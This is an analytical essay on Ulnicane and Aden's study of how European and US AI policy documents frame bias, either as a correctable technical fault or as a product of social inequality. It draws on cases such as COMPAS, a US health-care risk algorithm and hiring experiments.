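# Ulnicane and Aden on how AI policy frames bias

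## What the study asked and how it was done

In *Power and politics in framing bias in Artificial Intelligence policy* (2023), Inga Ulnicane and Aini Aden studied how governments, expert bodies and think tanks in Europe and the US wrote about bias in their first policies on artificial intelligence. They found two accounts of the problem, one that treats bias mainly as a technical fault and one that traces it to unequal societies. They argue that the choice between these accounts is political because each makes different remedies look sensible and suits different interests.

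Ulnicane was then a senior research fellow at De Montfort University in Leicester, where she studied the governance of emerging technologies. Aden was a third-year psychology student there and worked on the study during an internship from October 2020 to March 2021. Their article appeared in a special issue of *Review of Policy Research* on the politics and policy of AI, whose introduction Ulnicane wrote with Tero Erkkilä. In *Politics and Policy of Artificial Intelligence*, a blog post about the issue, Ulnicane explained that its nine articles start with migrants, minorities and others whom AI may harm, whereas political scientists usually start with global affairs and work down to social groups. The article on bias is among the opening articles.

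### Bias, and the people it falls on

Ulnicane and Aden are mostly concerned with bias in the moral sense, rather than statistical ideas such as selection bias, in which some members of a population are more likely than others to end up in a sample, whether or not this harms anyone. Their reference point is Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum's 1996 definition of biased computer systems as those that "systematically and unfairly discriminate against certain individuals or groups" in favour of others. Under this definition, a marking program that gives low scores to correct answers in a regional dialect is biased. A program that gives low scores to wrong answers also treats some pupils consistently worse than others, but on reasonable grounds. One that occasionally loses a paper at random is faulty but not biased, because its errors aren't systematic.

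Friedman and Nissenbaum also sorted bias by where it comes from:

- Pre-existing bias comes from institutions, practices and attitudes. A firm that has mostly promoted men trains a program on its promotion records, and the program learns to prefer men.
- Technical bias comes from the constraints of the tool. A website with room for ten plumbers on the screen lists them alphabetically, and Mr Young's phone stays silent.
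- Emergent bias appears only in use. A council designs an online benefits form for people at ease with computers, then closes its counter, and elderly claimants have no other way in.

Ulnicane and Aden lean towards social explanations of bias from the start. While defining their terms, before they report on any policy documents, they write that bias in AI is "not just an accidental by-product or technical error" but a reflection of power structures. This is nearly the same as one of the two framings they later describe. They therefore did not approach the documents neutrally, though that does not make their reading wrong.

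Intersectionality is the idea that disadvantages such as those of race, gender and class combine, so researchers must study them together. The term comes from the US legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw, who wrote in 1991 of "the need to account for multiple grounds of identity". In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested how well three commercial face-analysis programs could tell men from women in photographs. Error rates were at most 0.8 per cent for lighter-skinned men but reached 34.7 per cent for darker-skinned women. These figures describe products of 2018, but averages can still hide such differences. An auditor who compared all men with all women, or all lighter faces with all darker ones, would have averaged the results for darker-skinned women with those for a better-served group and understated the problem.

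Ulnicane and Aden use "intersectionality" in Crenshaw's sense, which covers more than error rates. In a passage that Ulnicane quotes in *Intersectionality in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Crenshaw says the problem lies less in the categories themselves than in the values people attach to them and the social hierarchies that result. Computer scientists tend to leave out these values and hierarchies. *Factoring the Matrix of Domination* (2023), a review of 30 papers on fairness in AI, found that researchers overwhelmingly reduced intersectionality to fairness scores for demographic subgroups, and that when they mentioned power, they mostly meant power within the process of building AI.

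### What a frame is

A frame is an account of a policy problem that sets out what is wrong and what to do about it. Ulnicane and Aden take the idea from Martin Rein and Donald Schön of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who in the 1990s described frames as "diagnostic/prescriptive stories". Rein and Schön wanted to know why some policy disputes persist however much evidence the parties collect. According to Dodge and Metze's (2024) summary in *Approaches to policy framing*, they concluded that people's frames shape which facts seem relevant to them. In the dispute over fracking, for example, one side points to economic benefits and the other to environmental destruction, and they can disagree without contesting each other's figures.

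The political theorist Carol Bacchi is more interested in what policies leave out. Every policy proposes some change and so implies that something is a problem. Bacchi (2010), in *Poststructuralism, Discourse and Problematization*, takes childhood obesity as an example. A government that pays for a campaign to get children moving makes the problem one of inactive children, whereas a government that bans fast-food advertising during children's programmes makes it one of aggressive advertisers. One of the six questions she asks of any policy is "Where are the silences?" In her view, the assumptions behind these silences are usually too deep for policy makers to notice, so she does not suppose that anyone created them deliberately.

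An invented sentence illustrates the method: "The hiring tool ranked women below men with the same qualifications." One official concludes from this that the tool learned from records with too few women in them. She asks the supplier to rebalance the data, test the tool again and publish the results. A colleague concludes from the same sentence that the firm has preferred men for decades and has now automated the preference. He wants to change who does the hiring and who builds the tools, and to give rejected candidates a way to challenge the result. They agree on every fact, but she doesn't address why the records include so few women or whether the firm should rank applicants by machine at all, and he doesn't say what an engineer should do with the tool when the next applications arrive.

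### From 49 documents to two framings

Ulnicane and Aden reused a set of 49 documents that Ulnicane, Knight and colleagues had assembled for *Framing governance for a contested emerging technology*, a 2021 study of how policy makers described the governance of AI. Policy documents, unlike scientific articles, have no central database, so that team had to write its own selection criteria. Each document had to feature AI in its title, summary or preface and deal with AI policy as a whole rather than AI in particular settings, such as schools or banks. It had to stand on its own, which ruled out replies to consultations. It also had to address policy at national, regional or global level, a rule meant to exclude ethics guidelines, which other researchers had already covered.

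The team looked only for texts in English, either originals or official translations, from the EU (which then included the UK), the US and international bodies based there. They started with 2016, when the first AI policy documents appeared, and stopped at the end of 2018 because they needed time to write their paper. To find documents, they followed policy debates, listed the main actors, searched several online collections and traced references from one document to the next. They acknowledged that they might have missed some documents.

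The 49 documents they selected are varied. They include three reports from the Obama White House, a House of Lords inquiry, the German national strategy, a union federation's list of principles, and papers from the consultancies Accenture and Tata. British bodies produced at least thirteen of them. Five of those thirteen belong to a single series by the Big Innovation Centre and a parliamentary group, and four of the five each came out of a single meeting. Ulnicane and Aden also applied their rule against ethics guidelines loosely, since the set includes *Ethically Aligned Design*, a long document on the ethics of AI from the engineers' association IEEE, which they cite often.

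From the 49 documents, Ulnicane and Aden picked those that "explicitly mention and meaningfully discuss bias". Of the rest, a few had nothing about bias and several mentioned it only in passing. Others touched on related topics, such as fairness or equal access, without connecting them to bias. Ulnicane and Aden don't say how much discussion counts as meaningful, so another pair of readers might have chosen different documents.

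Both of them then read the chosen documents closely. They developed categories for the analysis, wrote memos on the context of each document and its approach to bias, and talked the results over. They settled their questions only after an initial review of the material:

- What does "bias" mean in the document, and which groups do its authors name?
- Do the authors expect AI to remove human bias or to amplify it?
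- What do they give as the causes of bias in AI?
- What consequences do they describe?
- What remedies do they recommend?

The questions follow Rein and Schön's scheme, in which causes and consequences make up the diagnosis and remedies make up the prescription. The question about groups also revealed a silence in Bacchi's sense. Policy documents would list gender, race, ethnicity and sexual orientation together but hardly ever discuss how one disadvantage reinforces another, which is the central idea of intersectionality.

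As a last step, Ulnicane and Aden grouped the answers under the two framings. They call the framings "stylized" and do not assign each document to one or the other. That would have been difficult, because the British government's 2017 review of the AI industry, by Wendy Hall and Jérôme Pesenti, for example, contains both the hope that AI will reveal unconscious bias and the warning that an unrepresentative workforce will build bias into it.

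By 2021 several organisations had published reports devoted to gender and equality in AI, but Ulnicane and Aden deliberately left these out. They wanted to see how people write about bias when they are also writing about growth, skills and research funding, because a special report makes it easy for everyone else to treat the subject as a concern for women and minorities. The choice makes sense for a study of the mainstream, but it leaves out the fullest discussions of the subject. Ulnicane examined four of these reports in her 2024 article and found depth and detail that general documents lack, along with the same danger of pigeonholing.

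### How much the documents can prove

Ulnicane and Aden do not report how many documents they read closely, but they cite thirteen of the 49 in their findings. None of the thirteen is from the US federal government, although the original set included White House reports. The American documents they cite come from a Stanford study panel, the IEEE and the AI Now Institute, so they offer little support for conclusions about official US policy.

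Three of the thirteen documents are AI Now's annual reports for 2016, 2017 and 2018. Ulnicane and Aden quote these most, understandably, since they contain the most detailed treatment of bias in the set. Critics from inside the technology industry founded the institute at New York University in 2017, at first with money from technology companies. The IEEE, the French data protection authority CNIL and the European Commission all refer to AI Now in their own discussions of bias, so their agreement with the institute is not independent evidence. Ulnicane and Aden reasonably treat these references as a sign of influence, but the references also mean that the social framing may have had fewer separate origins than the number of documents suggests.

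Ulnicane and Aden call the technical framing "powerful" and "popular", but their study's design does not support either adjective. They give no counts of how often either framing occurs. Dodge and Metze, who reviewed 68 articles on policy framing from four journals, describe one group of researchers who measure a frame's dominance by how often a set of arguments appears, how many arguments cluster together and how long the cluster lasts. Qualitative researchers rightly reply that a single image can change a debate without ever being common, but they then have to show that the debate changed. Ulnicane and Aden neither measure the technical framing's dominance nor show that it changed the debate, and in their own sample the longest and most detailed discussions of bias come from its critics.

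Close reading can show that by the end of 2018 people writing AI policy in Europe and the US were using both ways of describing bias, each with its own causes and remedies. A few well-chosen quotations are enough to prove this. Close reading of these documents cannot show whether policy writers in Beijing or Nairobi also used both, or whether both remained in use after the arrival of chatbots such as ChatGPT, which came out four years after the last document in the set.

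The study also doesn't cover what governments did. Rein and Schön separated rhetorical frames, which researchers find in speeches and documents, from action frames, which they find by watching what officials do. Ulnicane and Aden studied rhetorical frames. They describe their work as a first step and ask others to look at media reports and funding programmes, and to check whether either framing led to concrete measures. In a later study, Pham and Davies (2024), whose work Bacchi discusses in *Governing AI*, got closer to a decision by applying her questions to a narrower set of documents, which the European Commission and its expert group on AI published between April 2018 and April 2021. They chose this set to understand how the proposal for the EU's AI Act came to make sense to the people behind it.

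Ulnicane and Aden suggest cautiously that those behind the technical framing "might have strong vested interests" in easy technocratic answers. This claim about motive fits poorly with Bacchi's view that policy makers seldom see their own assumptions. It is also the hardest of their claims to support from the finished texts they studied. Testing it would require drafts, minutes of meetings or interviews with the people who wrote the reports.

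## The technical framing: bias as a fault that can be corrected

In the technical framing, bias in AI is mainly a fault of data or design, and engineers can correct it by technical means. It also includes the hope that AI will help find and remove human bias.

### Samples, tests and opaque components

Statisticians use "bias" for an error that leans in one direction. In 2017 the AI Now Institute gave the example of a program that learns to recognise the faces of one racial group and then does worse on a more varied population. The Royal Society, Britain's academy of sciences, described much the same problem that year and called it sampling bias. An engineer can measure this kind of bias by working out the program's error rate for each group, then add photographs of the people it gets wrong and measure again. But AI Now warned that the statistical and moral senses of bias are seldom separate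 in practice, because a program that makes more mistakes about one group will often treat that group unfairly too.

In line with this idea, the documents Ulnicane and Aden studied give technical causes for bias. A House of Lords committee pointed to training data that represent the population poorly. In its 2018 report, AI Now blamed systems that had not been properly designed or tested for their task. The IEEE warned engineers that errors and biases can go unnoticed in "black-box" components, whose workings they cannot fully inspect. To correct these faults, the Lords wanted truly representative data and AI Now wanted trials before release. The Royal Society suggested that programmers limit how a system uses certain inputs, so that a lender's program might, for instance, ignore an applicant's sex.

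AI Now's reports appear repeatedly here, although they are also the main source of the social framing. Its writers evidently saw no conflict between testing a system before release and blaming an unequal society for what the tests find. People can support all these measures without holding the technical framing, which is the view that such measures are most of what the problem needs.

### The hope that AI will expose human bias

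In their review for the British government, Hall and Pesenti wrote that AI could bring unconscious bias "to the surface more effectively than has been done in the past". The IEEE thought well-designed systems could screen job applications more fairly than people do, but warned that careless use of AI at work was very likely to produce biased results.

Ulnicane and Aden found many examples in the documents of AI reproducing bias, but concrete examples of AI removing it were "difficult to find". They reasonably add that this may be partly because such cases are hard to detect. A woman who gets a job because a program ignored her sex has no reason to suspect that a recruiter would have turned her down, and journalists are unlikely to write about her. To find such cases, researchers have to know what people would have decided about the same applicants.

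The best argument for the technical framing is that people can examine and change a program in ways that they cannot with a person. Researchers have long sent employers invented applications that differ only in the name, but they cannot send hundreds of near-identical ones to a single recruiter without the recruiter noticing, as they can with a program. An and colleagues (2025), writing on VoxDev, a website for research on economic development, describe giving leading AI models about 361,000 invented résumés. The models favoured women and marked down Black men with identical qualifications. The researchers could isolate the effects of race and gender more precisely than any study of an individual recruiter could. A developer who then corrects a model changes every later decision it makes, whereas an employer who sends a thousand recruiters on a course has to rely on each of them to apply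 it.

### A health-care algorithm with the wrong target

US health systems run programmes that give patients with complicated illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so hospitals use commercial software to pick out the patients who need them most. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), examined one widely used product of this kind, using the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. They also had the algorithm's inputs, its scores and the outcome its makers had trained it to predict. Outsiders can rarely get these for commercial software, so the argument that programs are easy to examine holds only when their owners give outsiders access.

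The algorithm gave each patient a risk score. It selected the top 3 per cent for the programme automatically and referred those above the 55th percentile to their doctors, who decided whether to enrol them. Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. At the threshold for automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8.

The algorithm was biased because its manufacturer wanted to find people with serious health needs but trained it to predict how much each patient would cost in the following year. Black patients cost $1,801 a year less, on average, than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. This gap made cost a misleading measure of illness, even though sick people generally receive more care and insurers keep precise records of what they pay. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that the reasons for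 the gap include transport, the demands of work and childcare, doctors' perceptions of Black patients, and those patients' lower trust in the health system. Because the algorithm predicted costs about equally well for both groups, it scored people who had received less care as if they had been less ill.

Some of the remedies in the policy documents would have made no difference. The algorithm already ignored race. More representative data would have led to the same result, because the health system did spend less on Black patients. A trial before release would have revealed the problem only if the testers had checked illness as well as cost.

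Changing what the algorithm predicted reduced the bias. The researchers used the hospital's data to train three new algorithms that differed only in what they predicted. When the target was total cost, 14.1 per cent of the patients in the highest-risk group were Black. The figure was 21.0 per cent when the target was the cost of emergencies and hospital stays, and 26.7 per cent when it was the number of active chronic conditions. The manufacturer then repeated the original analysis on 3.7 million patients across the country and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. A new target that combined health with cost cut the excess to 7,758, a fall of 84 per cent. This was a test on records, and the researchers and the manufacturer were still working on a version for actual use when the article appeared.

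Doctors did much less to correct the disparity. Black patients made up 19.2 per cent of those who enrolled. If the hospital had chosen at random among patients with similar scores, the share would have been 18.3 per cent, and a difference that small could be due to chance. Enrolling the patients with the worst predicted health would have raised the share to 29.2 per cent.

The technical repair did not address the social reasons why Black patients received less care for the same illnesses, but it greatly reduced how much the algorithm carried that disadvantage into another programme. It also required a judgement about what the programme was for. Part of its purpose was to save money, and for that purpose alone cost was a reasonable thing to predict.

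### AI and recruiters compared

Two recent field experiments provide the kind of comparison the policy documents lacked. For *A Brave New World of Hiring*, Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026) advertised real jobs for programmers, web designers and content creators in the US and received 3,296 applications. They assigned most of the applicants at random to recorded interviews, in which people answer set questions alone, on video or audio. Professional recruiters and a widely used commercial AI tool then scored the same 1,019 interviews.

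Shortlists based on the AI scores contained over 10 percentage points more women than the recruiters' shortlists, and over 7 points more applicants from under-represented minorities, who were mostly Black or Hispanic. The AI scores were generally at least twice as good at predicting applicants' success in the job market a year later. The recruiters' scores varied with the time of day, and their opinion of an applicant's first answer affected their marks for later answers.

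A shortlist with more women is not necessarily less biased, since the recruiters could have been right about the men. The predictions are stronger evidence, but whether an applicant has a new job a year later depends on another employer, who may share the recruiters' prejudices. The comparison was also uneven, because the AI tool read only transcripts while the recruiters watched or listened. Part of the tool's advantage may come from not seeing or hearing the applicants, and an employer might get some of the same benefit by giving recruiters transcripts. The tool also learned its standards from people, since its makers had trained it on more than 125,000 interviews rated by human experts.

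Automation also disadvantaged women. When applicants only had to confirm their interest, 85 per cent did so, but only 68 per cent completed a live online interview and 40 per cent a recorded one. Women were 5.1 percentage points less likely than men to complete the recorded interview. The recording seems to have put people off more than the AI, because completion hardly changed when Avery and colleagues told applicants that AI would score them.

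In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) randomly assigned about 70,000 applicants for customer-service jobs in the Philippines to a human interviewer, an AI voice agent or a choice between the two. Human recruiters made every hiring decision. In the AI group, 9.73 per cent of applicants received job offers, compared with 8.70 per cent in the human group. In a survey, 3.30 per cent of the AI group reported gender discrimination, compared with 5.98 per cent of the human group. The survey recorded applicants' perceptions, so it cannot show whether equally able men and women had equal chances. Jabarian took an unpaid advisory post at the recruitment firm after the study ended.

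Other evidence is less encouraging. An employer who looked only at the women's results in An and colleagues' résumé test would have missed the models' bias against Black men. An audit by Galdón-Clavell found a similar problem in a partly automated public-employment system. According to *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of research on AI in recruitment, the audit covered about 497,000 pairings of candidates with vacancies. The overall figures showed parity, but there were disparities by salary, age and between people with different combinations of characteristics. Hall and Pesenti's hope now has some support for particular tools at particular stages of hiring, but none of these studies supports it for AI in general.

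### COMPAS and the choice of a measure

The main objection to the technical framing is that measurement cannot settle what counts as fair. The best-known example is COMPAS, a program that US courts use to estimate the risk that a defendant will reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica obtained the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and checked which of them faced new charges within two years. Among those who did not, 45 per cent of Black defendants had received a medium or high score, compared with 23 per cent of white defendants. COMPAS made the opposite mistake more often with white defendants. Among those who did face new charges, 48 per cent of white defendants had received a low score, compared with 28 per cent of Black defendants.

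Northpointe, the company that developed COMPAS, replied that a given score meant the same thing for both groups. ProPublica's own data largely supported this. Among defendants with medium or high scores, 63 per cent of Black defendants and 59 per cent of white defendants reoffended.

Both sides had their figures right. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved in 2016 that a risk score cannot generally be fair in both ways when the groups reoffend at different rates, and Alexandra Chouldechova published a closely related proof in 2017. To see why, suppose that a tool assesses two groups of 1,000 people each, and that 500 in group A and 300 in group B will reoffend. In each group, the tool flags 70 per cent of the reoffenders, and 70 per cent of the people it flags do reoffend.

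| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Reoffenders the tool flags (70%) | 350 | 210 |
| All the people it flags | 500 | 300 |
| People it flags wrongly | 150 | 90 |
| People who do not reoffend | 500 | 700 |
| Share of non-reoffenders it flags wrongly | 30% | about 13% |

A flag is equally reliable in both groups, and the tool catches the same share of reoffenders in each. Yet a person in group A who will never reoffend is more than twice as likely to get a flag as a similar person in group B. Chouldechova's formula gives the general rule. If *p* is the share of a group that reoffends, then:

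share of non-reoffenders flagged = share of reoffenders flagged × (1 − reliability) ÷ reliability × *p* ÷ (1 − *p*)

With both percentages at 70, this comes to 0.3 × *p* ÷ (1 − *p*). The result depends only on the reoffending rate, so it can be equal for the two groups only if they reoffend at the same rate. A tool that made no mistakes would also give equal results for both groups.

Officials could also insist on the 13 per cent figure for group A, which would allow about 64 wrong flags. If flags also had to stay 70 per cent reliable, the tool could catch only 150 of group A's 500 reoffenders, compared with 210 of the 300 in group B. Better data might reduce the number of errors, but someone would still have to decide who should bear the remaining ones, and that decision is political even when a programmer makes it by choosing a formula.

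Measurement is still useful despite the proof. The proof also applies to a judge who sorts defendants without a computer, but the judge's error rates are much harder to calculate. Mullainathan, who helped to prove the conflict, also worked on the health-care study. In that study, Obermeyer and colleagues acknowledged that an algorithm cannot meet every definition of fairness at once. They chose to require that patients with the same score be equally sick, because that definition was closest to the programme's purpose. Other people can dispute the choice because the researchers stated it and gave their reason.

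Measurement also needs care once someone has chosen what to measure. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, notes that auditors often compare a single figure with a fixed limit. In a small group, such as older women from one minority, a large gap may be due to chance, while in a large group a real gap may fall within the limit. He proposes statistical tests that account for the size of each group and show when it is too small to draw a conclusion. The records may also be misleading. Obermeyer and colleagues note that policing algorithms predict recorded crime, which partly reflects how closely the police watch different groups. If the police watch group A more closely, some of the difference between 500 and 300 comes from policing, and rearrest is a poor measure of crime, as cost was of illness.

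### How researchers use the word

Technical definitions are the norm in computer science. Ghosh and Wilson (2025), in *Bias is a Math Problem, AI Bias is a Technical Problem*, reviewed 189 papers on bias in AI from four leading publication venues over ten years. In 155 of them, or 82 per cent, the researchers gave no working definition of bias beyond a mathematical or technical one. Of these, 94 relied purely on mathematics, such as the difference between the numbers of men and women in a set of search results. The other 61 offered examples instead of a definition.

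Researchers who use a formula for bias need something to calculate, and do not necessarily believe that bias is only a technical matter. But if they give only the formula, readers cannot tell why they chose that measure over another, which is what the COMPAS dispute was about. Ghosh and Wilson also found that 163 of the papers presented a new test for bias or a new method of reducing it, while only 20 gave advice on using the results in real systems. Bias may be correctable in principle, but most of this research is far from correcting it in products that people use.

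In *Navigating the muddy waters of bias in artificial intelligence research*, Jarrahi, Karami and colleagues (2026) used software to sort the abstracts of 6,520 articles into topics. They distinguished a technical conception of bias, as a persistent departure from accuracy, from a sociotechnical one, as an unfair outcome that arises from technology and its social setting together. Many topics mixed the two, and in some, bias was not a fault. For example, designers of computer-vision systems build in the human tendency to look at the centre of a picture because it helps the systems predict what people will notice.

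Jarrahi and colleagues' sorting was rough in places. They put a topic about the speed and accuracy of training image-recognition networks on the sociotechnical side, although they describe its view of bias as narrowly technical. Their review is therefore better evidence that researchers use "bias" to mean several different things than of how many researchers hold each view.

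## The social framing: bias as a product of unequal societies

In the social framing, bias in AI reflects history, unequal power and the structure of society, so technical fixes alone cannot end it. "Bias" here has its everyday meaning, which the AI Now Institute's 2017 report described as judgement based on preconceived notions or prejudice instead of an impartial look at the facts. The report linked this meaning to the idea that different groups deserve equal treatment.

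### Causes and remedies in the documents

Several of the documents that Ulnicane and Aden read trace bias to inequalities much older than computers. In 2016 AI Now warned that a system trained on biased data could reproduce and magnify the bias, and that this would be harder to spot than ordinary prejudice. The warning is compatible with the technical framing's claim that programs are easier to examine than people, because a researcher with access to a program can test it thousands of times, while an applicant it rejects sees only the decision.

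The documents also attribute bias to the lack of diversity in the AI workforce. AI Now described developers as mostly male, generally highly paid and similar in their technical education. Both AI Now and the House of Lords committee noted that women did much of the early work in computing. According to AI Now, only men attended the 1956 Dartmouth workshop that launched AI as a field, and male colleagues received the credit for work by Margaret Masterman, who founded the Cambridge Language Research Unit.

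AI Now's 2018 report also named the AI industry as a cause of bias. A few companies dominated AI, governments regulated them weakly, and the engineers had little in common with the people affected by their systems, who often had no way to challenge a bad decision.

The remedies are just as varied. AI Now asked for new regulation and updated laws, and the French data protection authority CNIL wanted stronger rights for citizens and more information about decisions that affect them. Hall and Pesenti recommended unconscious bias training at universities and companies. Many documents called for a more diverse workforce, and AI Now wanted companies, universities and conferences to publish figures on women and minorities in AI research. The Lords wanted to involve philosophers, lawyers and social scientists. The IEEE suggested that people from groups at risk of discrimination should help find and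 correct bias.

AI Now did the most to combine these ideas into a single account. In its 2018 report, it argued that the focus on "discrete technical fixes" should widen to include the social settings in which people develop and use AI, and called for shifting the balance of power towards the public. Ulnicane and Aden credit its reports with bringing social aspects into other organisations' discussions of bias.

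### The theory behind the framing

Ulnicane and Aden's understanding of technology comes partly from the political theorist Langdon Winner, who argued in 1980 that a technology can favour some people without anyone intending to harm the rest. In such cases, he wrote, "the technological deck has been stacked long in advance". The US health-care algorithm, whose bias came from spending records, is a good example.

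Three other writers argue against technological fixes, which are technical remedies for problems with largely social causes. Meredith Broussard calls the belief that computational solutions are always superior "technochauvinism", and argues that a quick code update cannot remove structural bias. Ruha Benjamin warns that technical fixes can hide and even deepen discrimination because they look neutral compared with the open racism of the past. Evgeny Morozov worries that cheap, fast fixes weaken support for harder reforms.

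The health-care case only partly supports Broussard, because changing what the software predicted removed most of the measured disparity but not the unequal care behind it. Confirming Morozov's claim would require evidence that a hospital or government did less about unequal care because it had repaired its software, and Ulnicane and Aden cite no such case.

### Root causes without remedies

Ulnicane and Aden criticise the documents for not discussing how disadvantages combine, and for naming long-standing inequality as the root cause of bias while offering hardly any recommendations for reducing it. AI Now's 2018 report comes closest, but the structural change it proposes is mostly to how AI companies operate and would not directly alter schools, housing or policing.

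People who write AI strategies could recommend action where AI depends on another public service, even if they can reasonably say that they have no authority over schools or housing. If police records reflect heavier patrols in some districts, for example, the writers could advise police forces to correct how they record data before buying software that learns from it.

Ulnicane and Aden do not fill this gap. They propose that governments treat bias as a "wicked problem", a term that the planning scholars Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber introduced in 1973 for social problems with no agreed definition and no final solution. Science and technology cannot solve such a problem alone, so it needs a broader strategy with many actors and measures. Ulnicane and Aden discuss in detail who should take part but give little guidance on what those actors should do first.

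### Does "wicked problem" guide action or excuse inaction?

Rittel and Webber gave wicked problems ten features, and bias in AI has several of them. People disagree about what counts as fair, no one can say when the work is finished, and bias is often a symptom of another problem. Other features fit less well. Rittel and Webber thought that planners had no immediate test for a solution and could not undo their attempts, but the makers of the health-care algorithm could try a new target on old records before any hospital used it. This partial fit is not unusual, since the policy experts whom Peters and Tarpey surveyed for *Are wicked problems really so wicked?* (2019) saw few problems, if any, as having all the features.

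Turnbull and Hoppe reject the concept of wicked problems altogether. In *Problematizing 'wickedness'* (2018), they argue that people who work on policy make hard problems manageable by dividing them into smaller questions that can be partly answered. A hospital could decide this month what its algorithm should predict, and act on that decision while it starts a longer inquiry into why Black patients receive less care.

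The label "wicked problem" can also discourage people from acting. The Australia and New Zealand School of Government says the label makes it hard to know where to start and seems to offer only complete transformation or continuing defeat. A company that wanted to avoid an expensive repair could say that bias is a wicked problem and nobody should expect one firm to solve it.

The political scientist Brian Head, whom Ulnicane and Aden cite, defends the idea of wicked problems in *Forty years of wicked problems literature* (2019). He accepts that Rittel and Webber gave no clear account of how to improve policy. He wants to treat wickedness as a matter of degree and to combine the idea with research on how governments frame problems, design policies and build the capacity to carry them out. On this view, officials should manage a wicked problem rather than promise to solve it, and small adjustments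 may work better than an ambitious blueprint. Head also doubts that governments can resolve a messy problem by dividing it into small technical projects, because more data cannot settle a conflict of values. The COMPAS dispute supports his doubt, since accurate figures did not settle it.

Carol Bacchi's objection is more awkward for Ulnicane and Aden, because they use her work to look for silences in policy documents. In *troubling wicked problems*, Bacchi (2018) argues that the term "wicked problem" treats a problem as a fixed thing that simply exists, when researchers should ask how governing produced it. She draws on the political scientist Marlon Barbehön, who argues that problems called "wicked" become something for managers to handle indefinitely, while those called "tame" become routine and escape criticism.

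Barbehön's point about tame problems matters for AI because officials who think of the social side of bias as wicked and the technical side as tame may leave political choices, such as which error rates to equalise, to programmers. *Wicked tendencies in policy problems* (2017) uses disputes over climate change, genetically modified food and fracking to argue similarly that any policy problem can show wicked tendencies, however much scientific information is available.

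A more precise description than "wicked" would give officials better guidance. ANZSOG (2026) summarises a proposal to describe complex problems by how complicated the system is and how far the people involved differ in values, knowledge and power. When a medical scanner works badly on dark skin, almost everyone agrees that it should work better, so the main need is better data and testing. The arithmetic behind COMPAS is simple, but people disagree deeply about which errors are worse, so the main need is a public decision. The term "wicked" is useful as a warning against promising a cure, but it does not distinguish between these two cases.

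### Four reports on gender and AI

Ulnicane and Aden also want intersectional bias to be central to AI governance rather than a matter for separate reports. Ulnicane's 2024 article looks closely at four such reports:

- *Discriminating Systems* (2019), from AI Now, reviewed research and figures on diversity, pay and harassment in the AI industry.
- *AI and Gender* (2019), from the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge, grew out of a workshop with 47 participants.
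- *Artificial Intelligence and Gender Equality* (2020), from UNESCO, drew on consultations with 17 experts.
- *Where Are the Women?* (2021), from the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, analysed 19,535 career profiles, of which 11.3 per cent belonged to women.

The reports largely agree. They describe a vicious circle in which an industry of similar people builds its assumptions into products, and the products reinforce the stereotypes that keep other people out. One of their examples is voice assistants with female names and obedient personalities. They also agree that earlier diversity schemes failed. Women's share of US computer science degrees fell from 37 per cent in 1984 to 18 per cent in 2015. They therefore argue that hiring more women is not enough unless companies also change their culture and give women real influence.

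This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because the reports are not independent. UNESCO cited the two earlier reports, the Turing Institute reviewed the UNESCO and AI Now reports, and two of UNESCO's 17 experts had attended the Cambridge workshop.

In the four reports, Ulnicane found only one example of AI helping equality, which was software that helps employers write job advertisements in gender-sensitive language. More recent hiring experiments by Avery and colleagues and by Jabarian and Henkel offer stronger examples, so the reports lack success stories partly because they came out earlier.

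She also criticises the reports for coming from a few elite institutions in the Global North, the world's richer countries. Many of the experts were from Britain and the US, and the people in the Turing Institute's profiles averaged almost 20 years of experience. The reports included little from the perspective of people who label data or moderate content, often for low pay and in poorer countries. By the reports' own reasoning, a narrow group of authors is likely to miss problems its members have never experienced.

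### Does a more diverse workforce build fairer systems?

Hall and Pesenti stated as a fact that a diverse group of programmers "reduces the risk of bias embedding into the algorithm". Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2020) tested this idea in *Biased Programmers?* with about 400 machine-learning engineers, most of them from a university training course. Each engineer wrote a program to predict people's scores in an international mathematics test from the kind of information on a job application. Some engineers received representative data, while others received data that left out certain kinds of people. Some of those with the poorer data also received a reminder about bias, either alone or with a short guide to correcting it. The researchers compared the predictions with real scores and tested whether changing only a person's gender changed the prediction.

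Biased data caused most of the bias. Cowgill and colleagues found no evidence that women or minority engineers wrote less biased code. Engineers who did well on a psychological test of unconscious bias didn't write less biased code either. The technical guide helped those who understood it, but most engineers did not follow its advice.

Mixed teams might still have an advantage. Two men's programs tended to make similar errors, so averaging a man's predictions with a woman's gave more accurate results than averaging two men's. This improved accuracy but did not necessarily reduce bias.

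The experiment included only about 20 Black or Latino engineers, roughly 5 per cent of the total, which was too few to detect a modest difference. The researchers had also decided in advance what the program should predict and which data it should use. Supporters of diversity can reply that a mixed team matters most before anyone writes code, when people decide what to build and for whom. Amazon's abandoned hiring tool, a common example in the four reports, marked women down because it learned from mostly male employment records. A team of women with the same instructions and records might well have built the same tool, but it might also have questioned the records sooner.

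*Improving Fairness in Machine Learning Systems* (2018) gives some support to this reply. In interviews, 35 practitioners at ten large companies said their teams often struggled to foresee which groups a product might treat unfairly. In *The Role of Team Diversity in AI Systems Development* (de Souza Santos, Baldassarre and Magalhaes, 2026), 25 members of four AI teams described how having varied colleagues had helped. One recalled that a deaf colleague had led the team to rethink how people would use its product, and another that the team had added people with vitiligo, a skin condition, to its data. These accounts of how diversity could help are believable, but the researchers did not measure any products. They also acknowledge that participants, who were not anonymous, may have given the answers that sounded best.

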